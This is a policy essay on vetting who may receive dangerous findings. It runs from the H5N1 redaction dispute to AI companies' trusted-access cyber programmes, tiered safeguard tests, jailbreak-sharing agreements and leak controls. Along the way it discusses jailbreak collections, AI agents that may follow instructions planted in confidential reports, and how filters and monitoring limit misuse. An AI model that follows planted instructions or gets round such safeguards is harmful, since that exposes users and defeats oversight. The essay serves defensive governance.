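In 2011 US officials set out to share dangerous research with selected recipients, but the plan failed before anyone had screened an applicant. Two teams funded by the US government had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections by January 2012 had died. Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center submitted its paper to *Science*, and the team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

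The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both manuscripts. On 20 December 2011 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, announced the board's nonbinding advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The announcement added that the government was working on a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need for the details. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints this statement, along with an article of 31 January 2012 in which the board's members described their recommendation as unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences. By then the researchers had begun a 60-day pause in their experiments to allow time for discussion.

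Fouchier and colleagues disagreed with the board but respected its advice. They asked who would identify the people who needed to know, and how. Their own list started with the public health services of 16 countries and territories where the virus had infected people or animals, including China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and Vietnam. They also included international reference laboratories, companies developing tests, vaccines and drugs, and research groups that might create a dangerous variant without realising it. All of these groups had a plausible use for the details, but they probably also contained a large share of the people with the skill to misuse them.

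On 16 and 17 February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. Restricted sharing worked for this small invited group, but extending it to everyone on a list like Fouchier's was harder. The participants discussed what criteria recipients would have to meet, which organisation would govern access, and whether the details would stay confidential. Some observed that no practical mechanism existed, and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed because the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health agencies urgently needed the findings, but that the world might need a mechanism for selective sharing later.

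International obligations made the problem worse. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, countries that supply influenza samples share in the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of those countries might see restrictions on the results as a breach of the bargain and supply fewer samples.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could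 damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that the health benefits would come more slowly. Both sides agreed that governments badly needed a way to share such findings selectively.

The US government accepted the advice on 20 April, and both journals published. That June, the Associated Press (2012) reported that the teams said their revisions dealt mainly with matters such as the findings' importance for public health, and less with the experimental details. One dissenting member wrote to the NIH that the second review had been flawed, a complaint Scientific American covered in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting them to selected readers.

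The board reversed its position partly because there was no way to select recipients, but it also had new evidence about risks and benefits, and it never stated how much weight it gave each consideration. The case is therefore good evidence that governments cannot agree on eligible recipients, a verifier and a secure channel during the few months that a paper waits for publication, but it doesn't prove that nobody can vet scientists to receive dangerous findings. In 2012 nobody had the precise definition of a legitimate user that Steph Guerra of RAND considers necessary for managed access.

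Choosing who should receive details of a jailbreak is easier when it affects hosted AI models, because only a handful of companies can fix it. A flaw in an open-weight model is closer to the H5N1 case, since anyone in any country may be running a copy. AI still has no general counterpart to the mechanism the board wanted. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of any binding verification regime for access to models among the gaps in regulation.

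### Five hard cases

The definition of a verified researcher includes an affiliation, so taken literally it excludes independent researchers, who may have found more jailbreaks than most university departments. It is more sensible to treat an affiliation as one way for a researcher to show that somebody will hold her to account. An independent researcher can show this by other means, such as a sponsor who accepts responsibility for her or a record of reporting flaws privately. If she can't secure her own equipment, she can work in an environment that the verifier controls.

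A startup that competes with the sharer can easily prove its identity, affiliation and competence, but its purpose is mixed. It may want the sharer's list of failed safeguards both to repair its own model and to win the sharer's customers. It should not be excluded for that reason, because the large companies that already exchange such lists also compete with each other. A covered-use clause can forbid it to use the material in marketing. The harder problem is that the sharer gains if the startup stays weak, so a refusal on security grounds will look suspect even when it is honest. Someone other than the sharer should therefore make the final decision on such an application.

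US export law may make it harder to share safety information with a foreign doctoral student. Suppose a Chinese citizen at an American university asks for the results of a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the results contain controlled technical information, the law treats showing them to her as an export to China, even if she never leaves the campus. The rule also covers citizens of allied countries. In an example from Lawfare, an American tester in Washington who sends evaluation results to a British colleague in California has made an export to the United Kingdom. Research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt, but government-funded work loses the exemption if the government insists on a security review before publication. A decision to restrict a result can therefore create the legal barrier to sharing it with the student.

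Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, with deeper checks for more sensitive access. By one estimate, roughly 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a ban on foreigners would wrongly exclude many people. The article's model is an arms-export rule that looks for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. This rule may still count against a foreign student, since she presumably keeps in touch with her family at home. If she needs a licence, someone must apply for her individually and keep her away from the material until the decision arrives. For some weapons-related data, US policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals.

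An employee who changes jobs keeps her identity and skills but loses her affiliation, and perhaps her purpose and secure equipment. Approval should therefore cover a person only for a particular post and project, and end when she leaves. This depends on the old employer promptly telling the verifier, and RUSI found weaknesses in this kind of reporting. If she moves to a rival, only a continuing duty of confidentiality protects what she already knows, and a new check by the rival's verifier doesn't strengthen that protection.

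The definition does not cover an AI agent using a verified person's account, because an agent has no employer or passport. Since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity access programme to log in with a hardware key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this from the initial identity check, which ties a real person to the account. The key protects the account at every later login. Neither shows who or what is using the account after login. A researcher who has passed every check can tell an agent to read 400 confidential reports overnight, and the agent may send the contents to another company's servers or follow instructions that somebody planted in one of the reports.

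A verified person should be responsible for whatever her AI agent does, but that alone doesn't protect the information. An agreement could also require her to declare the agent, give it narrower access than her own, log what it reads and sends, and get approval for the system it runs on. If an agreement doesn't mention agents, it is safer to assume that it doesn't cover their use.

### Who should do the verifying

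Companies now do most of the verifying. They know their own material, can act within hours and bear some of the consequences of a mistake. They can also be too lenient because they profit from customers, or too harsh because they compete with some applicants. The Atlantic Council describes weaknesses in the American approach of letting each company decide which customers are a security risk. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. The subsidiaries would have passed a check on where the customer was registered.

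Governments can look at material that companies can't, such as intelligence files, and can keep it confidential. In California, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a job candidate must disclose its scope and let the candidate ask for a copy, which defeats a counterintelligence check. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. That would work, but the applicant couldn't see the evidence and so couldn't answer it.

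The criteria can also be secret. Constantin (2026) reported in July 2026, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, an official confirmed that the government had completed its voluntary framework for evaluating new models but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to join the related "trusted partner" programme, but its rules remained unclear to outsiders. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the companies that had read the framework were the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. These schemes concern access to models,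 not safety documents, but in either case a startup can't prepare to meet criteria it can't read.

Government verification does not have to be secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the classified threshold in the American order with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand information from developers and evaluate their models. For any scheme, public or private, RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused.

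A neutral body could publish its criteria and hear appeals without a commercial stake in the outcome. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. Accrediting evaluators is close to verifying institutions. A neutral body would lack a government's access to intelligence and a company's knowledge of the material, and its independence would depend on who funds it. An association of large AI developers would not be neutral, since its members compete with many of the applicants.

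Dividing the work among several verifiers seems better than giving it all to one. A neutral body could check identity, affiliation and security against published criteria and hear appeals. For the few most dangerous kinds of material, a government could answer a narrow question about security concerns. The company holding the information would decide only whether a given item suits a given project, and would explain any refusal.

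If approval by one verifier counted with all the others, applicants would fill in only one set of forms, but the error rates would change. Suppose five verifiers each catch 95 per cent of malicious applicants and their errors are independent. A malicious applicant can try all five, so about 11 of the 50 get in, compared with two or three under a single verifier. Wrongful refusals of honest applicants who persist almost disappear. In reality the errors would overlap, because a good forgery may fool every verifier, so both effects would be smaller. Sharing refusals as well as approvals would stop applicants from trying one verifier after another, but one verifier's mistaken refusal would then count against an honest researcher with all the others.

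Even after a verifier confirms that a recipient is trustworthy, the holder of the information or the holder's government may have reasons to make that recipient wait. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying Politico, reported in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody had questioned the institute's competence or honesty. An American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models.

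Recognition therefore makes most sense for facts that don't vary with the request. A second verifier can reasonably accept that a named person works at a named university and that the university's systems passed an inspection in the past year, provided it learns when either stops being true. Whether the researcher needs a particular set of jailbreaks depends on the project and the material, so the holder should decide that for each request.

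## Verification programmes already in use

The largest AI companies already check applicants in these ways, mostly to decide who may use a model and rarely who may read a document. In a trusted-access programme, an AI company gives verified users model capabilities that it withholds from the public. In cybersecurity, this often means that the version of a model for verified users will write code that exploits a security flaw, which the public version refuses to do.

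A company can block a request to a hosted model or cut off the user, but it can't take back a document that someone has read. Restricted sharing can therefore use the same checks on identity, employer, purpose and security before admitting someone, but not most of the controls that apply afterwards. If those later controls work, a trusted-access programme can vet its members less strictly than a scheme for sharing jailbreaks could.

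### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security specialists, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, investigating break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. Red is for approved businesses, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have it by exception.

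An individual applicant first goes through Persona, a company that verifies identities for other firms. According to Biometric Update, the process includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks (the kind a bank makes before opening an account) and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI then decides whether to grant access, weighing the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion is sensible but unusual, because it depends on what other people would gain from admitting the applicant.

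Since 1 September 2026, an approved individual must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, the physical key mentioned earlier. Members without one keep their ordinary ChatGPT account but lose the extra access. Before OpenAI tightened the rule over the summer, its *Advanced Account Security* required members using the most permissive models to turn on a security setting by 1 June, and that setting also accepted passkeys stored in software. Organisations could instead attest that their staff log in by a phishing-resistant method, so OpenAI took their word for something it enforced directly for individuals.

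An organisation applies once, through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills, planned work and the workspace it will use. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. After approval, reduced refusals apply only when an administrator has enabled them for particular people or projects and someone has turned them on for the request.

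A member's permissions also depend on the model. With Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November 2026, needs a separate approval on top of Red, and organisations using it through OpenAI's programming interface must connect from a network address that OpenAI has listed in advance. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set, a safeguard that does not depend on the user's honesty.

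Institutions that share AI safety information could copy the practice of approving people for a particular level of danger. A researcher cleared to read about a weakness in today's chatbots would then need a new check before receiving the same kind of report about a much more capable model.

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with the models' other safeguards.

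### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with organisations it had chosen itself when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Sharing information was also part of the project. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners would exchange findings and best practices as far as they were able, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

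When Anthropic was extending access to its model to more governments and companies, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described a dilemma. Giving the model to too few organisations leaves the rest unable to prepare for attacks that use similar models, while giving it to too many risks leaking the capabilities to criminals and foreign governments. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for wide release. Until it had them, choosing members carefully was the main protection.

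A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
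|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
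| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None set |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Organisations attest that they use multi-factor login and that they replace their software's keys at least every seven days. The requirements become stricter on 15 December.

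Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. An established testing firm can offer one item from a list, such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with none of these can still apply if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. This lets young companies apply without relying on reputation. Independent researchers cannot apply for this tier, however good their record, because it is closed to individuals.

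Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm for itself, such as an entry in a public register, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It relies more on trust when checking security. Its software keeps a workspace inactive until certain settings meet the tier's requirements, but Anthropic cannot tell from those settings whether an employer ran the background checks it attested to. The employer also chooses which members of its named testing team get access. At this tier, Anthropic therefore verifies an institution and lets it vouch for its staff, which has the weaknesses that RUSI found in such arrangements.

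Data retention partly makes up for this. Members must let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse. By default, Anthropic also requires that people be able to review alerts from its automated monitoring. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. But organisations that were already exempt from retention for Anthropic's top models may use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping any records. These organisations may deserve the exemption, but Anthropic would be much less likely to find out if it had misjudged one of them.

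An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems and must list what it cannot do at the tier below. Anthropic sets out its own requirements but does not describe the government's part in the review, so a foreign electricity company can't tell what American officials would look for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that existing Glasswing members moved into this top tier without fresh approval for the models they already used, so its first members joined under the earlier arrangements.

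Applicants who fail can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier receive that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of their application. Persona holds the ID images, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic can look at them when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

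The benefits of Glasswing look large, though the figures come from Anthropic and its partners. From April to July 2026, partners confirmed at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems. By October, Anthropic had found 5,500 more by scanning open-source code, and reviewers have rated over 33,000 of the total critical or high in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. That may be right, but finding a flaw protects people only if it is then repaired. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) states that the partners' figures come from 33 reports, and that fewer than half of the organisations shared how many flaws they had patched.

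### Anthropic's test of its tiers

Before opening the new tiers, Anthropic measured how much each set of safeguards limited Claude Opus 5.5. It used CyScenarioBench, which consists of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
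|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without programme access, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four all succeeded. The Red Team result was 68 per cent, almost the same as the model's 67.6 per cent without safeguards.

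An impostor with Red Team Access would succeed on these challenges about eight times as often as one with Defense Access. Anthropic can therefore reasonably decide Defense applications in two days and spend weeks on other applications.

Blocked attempts also help with monitoring. Someone misusing Defense Access on tasks like these would be blocked about a dozen times for every success, which Anthropic should notice if it keeps the records. Someone misusing Red Team Access would not be blocked, so Anthropic has to recognise abuse from the content of the work, and an attack on a company that has not agreed to a test can look just like a test that a company has agreed to.

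The number of attempts is small, however. Even if all 50 had been independent, blocking every one would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level), and five attempts at one challenge are not really independent. The four successes under Defense Access might all have come from one challenge or from four different ones. If every attempt at every challenge had an 8 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

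The challenges also can't show how the two upper tiers differ. Help Net Security reports that Red Team members still face real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, but none of the 50 attempts triggered one. The results count only successful attacks, so a hospital's security team can't use them to estimate how often Defense Access would refuse its legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters may still wrongly block some of members' work while it refines them.

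Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could safely share advanced capabilities with more defenders. The results partly support that claim. The trials tested what a model will do for a member of each tier, but not whether members are who they claim to be or will do what they promised. If a criminal gang set up a plausible testing firm and got Red Team Access, the filters would work as they did in the trials, and the gang could use a model that completes two-thirds of the operations.

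The gap is wider for restricted sharing. A jailbreak collection has no filter that shows one reader the defensive uses and hides the harmful ones from another. The closest equivalent to an access tier is an edited version, such as one that describes the categories of attack but omits the prompts.

### Giving out findings instead of the model

Both companies also let verified firms use a restricted model on behalf of customers who don't have access to it. OpenAI expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program on 10 August 2026 and named 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Partners can use the models to look for weaknesses in a client's systems. The client receives the results but not access to the models (Help Net Security, *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, 2026). Identity checks, limits on the test and human oversight vary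 by engagement, so the protection depends on each contract.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, because someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot ask for an attack tool instead. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which reports each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic also lets approved firms run managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and review what customers get. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers could prompt the model themselves.

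This arrangement works better for sharing information than the tiers do. If a large developer has a collection of jailbreaks and a startup wants to know whether its model is vulnerable, the developer or a neutral tester could run the collection against the model and report which kinds of harmful request got through. The startup would learn where its defences fail without seeing the prompts, and a dishonest startup would gain little it could use against anyone else.

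The startup exposes its weaknesses to the tester, which is a serious drawback if the tester is also a competitor. It also never receives the examples, so it can't train a filter on them. The method is better for finding weaknesses than for fixing them, and it would still need a way to verify that the startup controls the model it submits. Otherwise an attacker could submit a copy of somebody else's model and learn its weaknesses.

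### OpenAI's access to GPT-Rosalind for biodefence

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for life sciences research. Companies can get access for approved research after a governance review, and government and public-health teams can request reviewed access for research and preparedness. The Rosalind Biodefense Program gives free use of the model to teams building defences against biological threats.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names some of the organisations involved. Fourth Eon Biosecurity develops software that screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether the model can help its scientists find promising medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is working to speed up vaccine development. These are well-known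 bodies or specialists with a clear defensive purpose, so OpenAI had little reason to doubt who they were. It will be harder to verify the less familiar applicants that OpenAI has invited from anywhere in the world.

The application for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is closer to a grant proposal than to an identity check. Applicants describe what they will build, why AI is useful for it, what success would look like and how they will conduct the work responsibly. The form has separate parts on biosecurity, on security and access controls, and on the team's readiness. A detailed proposal is harder to fake than a statement of purpose, and experts can judge whether the proposed work needs the model.

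OpenAI also favours projects with a clear plan for distributing their results widely. This works well for an early-warning system, but it is risky when the result is a method of altering a virus. Reviewers therefore have to judge the likely results as well as the people, because a trustworthy team that publishes a dangerous method does as much damage as a leak.

OpenAI says it contacts applicants who qualify but receives too many applications to give the others detailed feedback, though they may submit a revised proposal. An honest team that is rejected won't know whether the problem was its biology, its security or its credentials. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for dishonest applicants to learn what to fake, but OpenAI could tell applicants which part of the form was too weak without revealing how it detects fraud.

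### Three older systems for sharing sensitive data

Public bodies have been vetting researchers who want to study sensitive data for longer than AI companies have. Three of their systems, in the European Union, Britain and the United States, divide decisions about access differently from how the AI companies do.

| | EU vetted researchers | UK accredited researchers | US controlled-access genomic data |
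|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines | De-identified data held by public authorities | Genetic and health data about individual research participants |
| Who may apply | Researchers at research organisations, independent of commercial interests | People with quantitative training or experience who pass a course | Senior investigators whose institution supports the request |
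| Who decides | A national regulator | The UK Statistics Authority | A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| Length of approval | Set for each request | Five years for the person, with separate approval of each project | One year, renewable |

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers use data from large platforms to study the systemic risks the platforms create and what the platforms do about them. Applicants must disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, request only what the project needs, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on each application. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

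The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to rule. Before the regulator ends a researcher's access because she no longer meets the conditions, it must let her respond. The Article provides no appeal for a researcher whose application the regulator refuses, so she would have to rely on national law.

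Britain verifies researchers under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A researcher normally needs a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience, and must pass training in handling confidential data. Anyone who unlawfully discloses personal information from the data can be imprisoned for up to two years, which is a much stronger deterrent than losing access to a model.

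Statistical offices organise such access around the "Five Safes", which are safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Strength in one can offset weakness in another. For example, a moderately trusted researcher may work with sensitive records inside a secure system if staff check her results before they leave it. Anthropic's tiers follow similar logic, since strong filters on the model's output allow lighter checks on the person.

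The NIH committee for a genomic dataset mainly checks whether the proposed research fits what participants consented to. A person who gave DNA for research on diabetes may not have agreed to its use in other studies. The investigator applies with an official of her institution, which shares responsibility for how she uses the data. If the committee refuses, she can revise and resubmit the request.

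Of the three, the European system has the most to offer AI safety, because a platform under study cannot choose who investigates it, though it can object to a request on stated grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic choose the members of their programmes, alone or with the US government. That is easier to defend when the programme shares a hacking tool than when it shares evidence of the company's own failures. For such evidence, a regulator or neutral body could approve the researcher and let the company object only if disclosure would create a specific security risk.

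The British practice of approving people and projects separately would also transfer easily to AI safety information. A university researcher could prove her identity and training once, then apply separately for access to each jailbreak collection or incident report.

The comparison is limited because these systems mainly protect people who appear in the data. Staff can remove names and small numbers from a table of results without changing its conclusion, but if the conclusion is itself a working attack, removing such details wouldn't make it safe to release. The EU's duty to publish results would also need to change for the most dangerous findings, perhaps to require publishing the conclusion and depositing the method with the verifier.

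### Evidence of wrongful admissions and refusals

Most public evidence about refusals consists of complaints, which outsiders cannot verify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one applicant said he had passed Persona's check but kept receiving a message that his identity could not be verified or his account was ineligible. He said support staff told him they could not find out which reason applied, and that Anthropic's programme had verified him instantly.

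Another user had held access since April, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. His work email address did not qualify for the new account security, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. He opened a new account, passed the identity check again and received the same refusal. OpenAI may have had reasons that neither man knew about. But it had already approved the second man, and a change of email address has no bearing on his honesty.

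OpenAI has admitted one mistake, apologising for a disruption that led it to ask some users to verify again. It told them to reapply under the current requirements and warned that doing so might not restore their access. This is the clearest documented case of a verifier's error burdening members, though OpenAI did not say how many people it affected.

Evidence about wrongful admissions is scarcer. The two companies' guides to their cybersecurity programmes give no figures for applications, approvals, refusals or members removed for misuse, so outsiders cannot estimate the rate of wrongful admissions or wrongful refusals. A low number of removals would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the checks work or that the monitoring misses misuse.

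A company could measure wrongful admissions the way Anthropic tested its filters, by deliberately attacking the system. It would hire testers to apply under invented identities with forged references, and count how many were admitted. Even if 50 such applications were all rejected, the true rate of wrongful admission could still be about 6 per cent. In the earlier example, checks that caught 98.6 per cent of impostors had even odds of keeping out all 50 malicious applicants. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its checks reach that level, the company would need more than 200 test applications, all of them rejected.

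## Keeping shared information within the group

A recipient who passes every check can still forward a file to the wrong person, or later decide that it should be public. Organisations that share sensitive safety information therefore attach conditions to it, though these can only make a leak less likely or limit the damage. Most of the conditions come from computer security, where companies have long warned one another in confidence about software flaws.

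### The conditions and what each prevents

A confidentiality agreement makes unauthorised disclosure a breach of contract. It deters companies that have money and a reputation to lose. But it doesn't bind a stranger who finds the material on a forum, and it can't override a law that requires a recipient to inform its government. Microsoft faces such laws in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws in its products. Members must sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Microsoft also excludes companies that make or sell attack tools.

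Honest recipients also leak information when they don't know how widely they may share it. The Traffic Light Protocol addresses this with labels that the source puts on a document or message. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines four labels in its standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* reported that version 2.0 added a stricter form of the AMBER label.

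| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals taking part in the exchange |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Under AMBER, an AI company that also sells cloud services, such as Amazon or Microsoft, could pass a jailbreak on to its business customers, while AMBER+STRICT would limit it to the company's own staff. RED is stricter still and would require the engineers who build the filters to take part in the exchange themselves. The protocol relies on recipients to follow the labels, so it prevents misunderstandings but does nothing to stop someone who intends to leak.

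An embargo forbids disclosure until a set date or event. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the team behind the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), explained that members may not release their own protections before Microsoft releases its security update. A published detection rule would show attackers where to look for the vulnerability. Microsoft also sends members the details only as far in advance as they need to prepare, which leaves little time for a leak to do harm. A jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so AI developers would have to choose a date for the embargo to end and review that date.

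In a secure environment, recipients can query material without taking a copy, as in the trusted research environments proposed for pathogen data. Microsoft similarly set up centres in China where the government could inspect its source code for hidden backdoors. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had closed the centres and that nobody had visited one since 2019.

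Logs of who opened, searched or exported a file can reveal a bulk download and narrow the list of suspects after a leak, but they don't show whether someone photographed the screen. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) also requires members to report how useful the data was within 10 days of each monthly update, and which flaws they built protections against within 30 days. These reports would help Microsoft notice a company that takes the information every month but never builds anything from it.

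Expelling a member who leaks information stops them from receiving more and gives the remaining members a reason to comply. It works best on a company that wants a continuing supply of information, and hardly at all on someone who wants only a single document.

### The Frontier Model Forum's nine covered uses

A recipient can keep information confidential and still misuse it, for instance by using a competitor's safety data to build a more capable model. Sharing agreements therefore also limit how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published the nine uses that its members' agreement covers.

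| Covered use | What members may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change safety-specific development practices, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including attacks by their own testers |
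| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations of capabilities and safety |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in their own systems |

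Almost all of these limits depend on purpose. Six of the nine descriptions use a word such as "only", "solely" or "limited" to restrict use to safety and security. Suppose two members train their models on the same shared jailbreak collection. One trains its model to refuse such requests, while the other uses the collection's good examples of difficult chemistry questions to improve its model's chemistry. Only the first use is covered.

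The wording leaves some cases open. The entry on vulnerability assessments covers only an organisation's own systems, while the entry on model evaluations has no such restriction. A member that ran shared jailbreaks against a competitor's model could plausibly call this an evaluation. Using the results in a sales presentation, however, would fall outside all nine uses.

A breach of these limits would be much harder to notice than a leak, because nothing has to appear in public. The FMF's brief describes no audit or penalty. Other members would probably learn of a breach from an employee who objected, or from a product or paper in which the contributor recognised its own material. A contributor could improve its chances of detecting a breach by adding a harmless invented phrase to the file. If a competitor's model later completed the phrase, the competitor had probably trained on the file.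 But the phrase wouldn't show whether it did so to build a safeguard or to make the model better at chemistry.

The FMF could adopt MAPP's reporting rule and ask each member what it built from a shared item and which of the nine covered uses applies. This would identify a member that had no covered use to report. A member that used the material for both a safeguard and something else could report only the safeguard, so the FMF would need an auditor with access to training records to check for the second use.

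### How the chance of a leak grows with the group

Let p be the chance that one recipient leaks the information within a year. If n recipients behave independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 1 per cent as an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

| Recipients | Leak within a month | Within a year | Within five years |
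|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5% | 6% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 100 | 8% | 63% | 99% |
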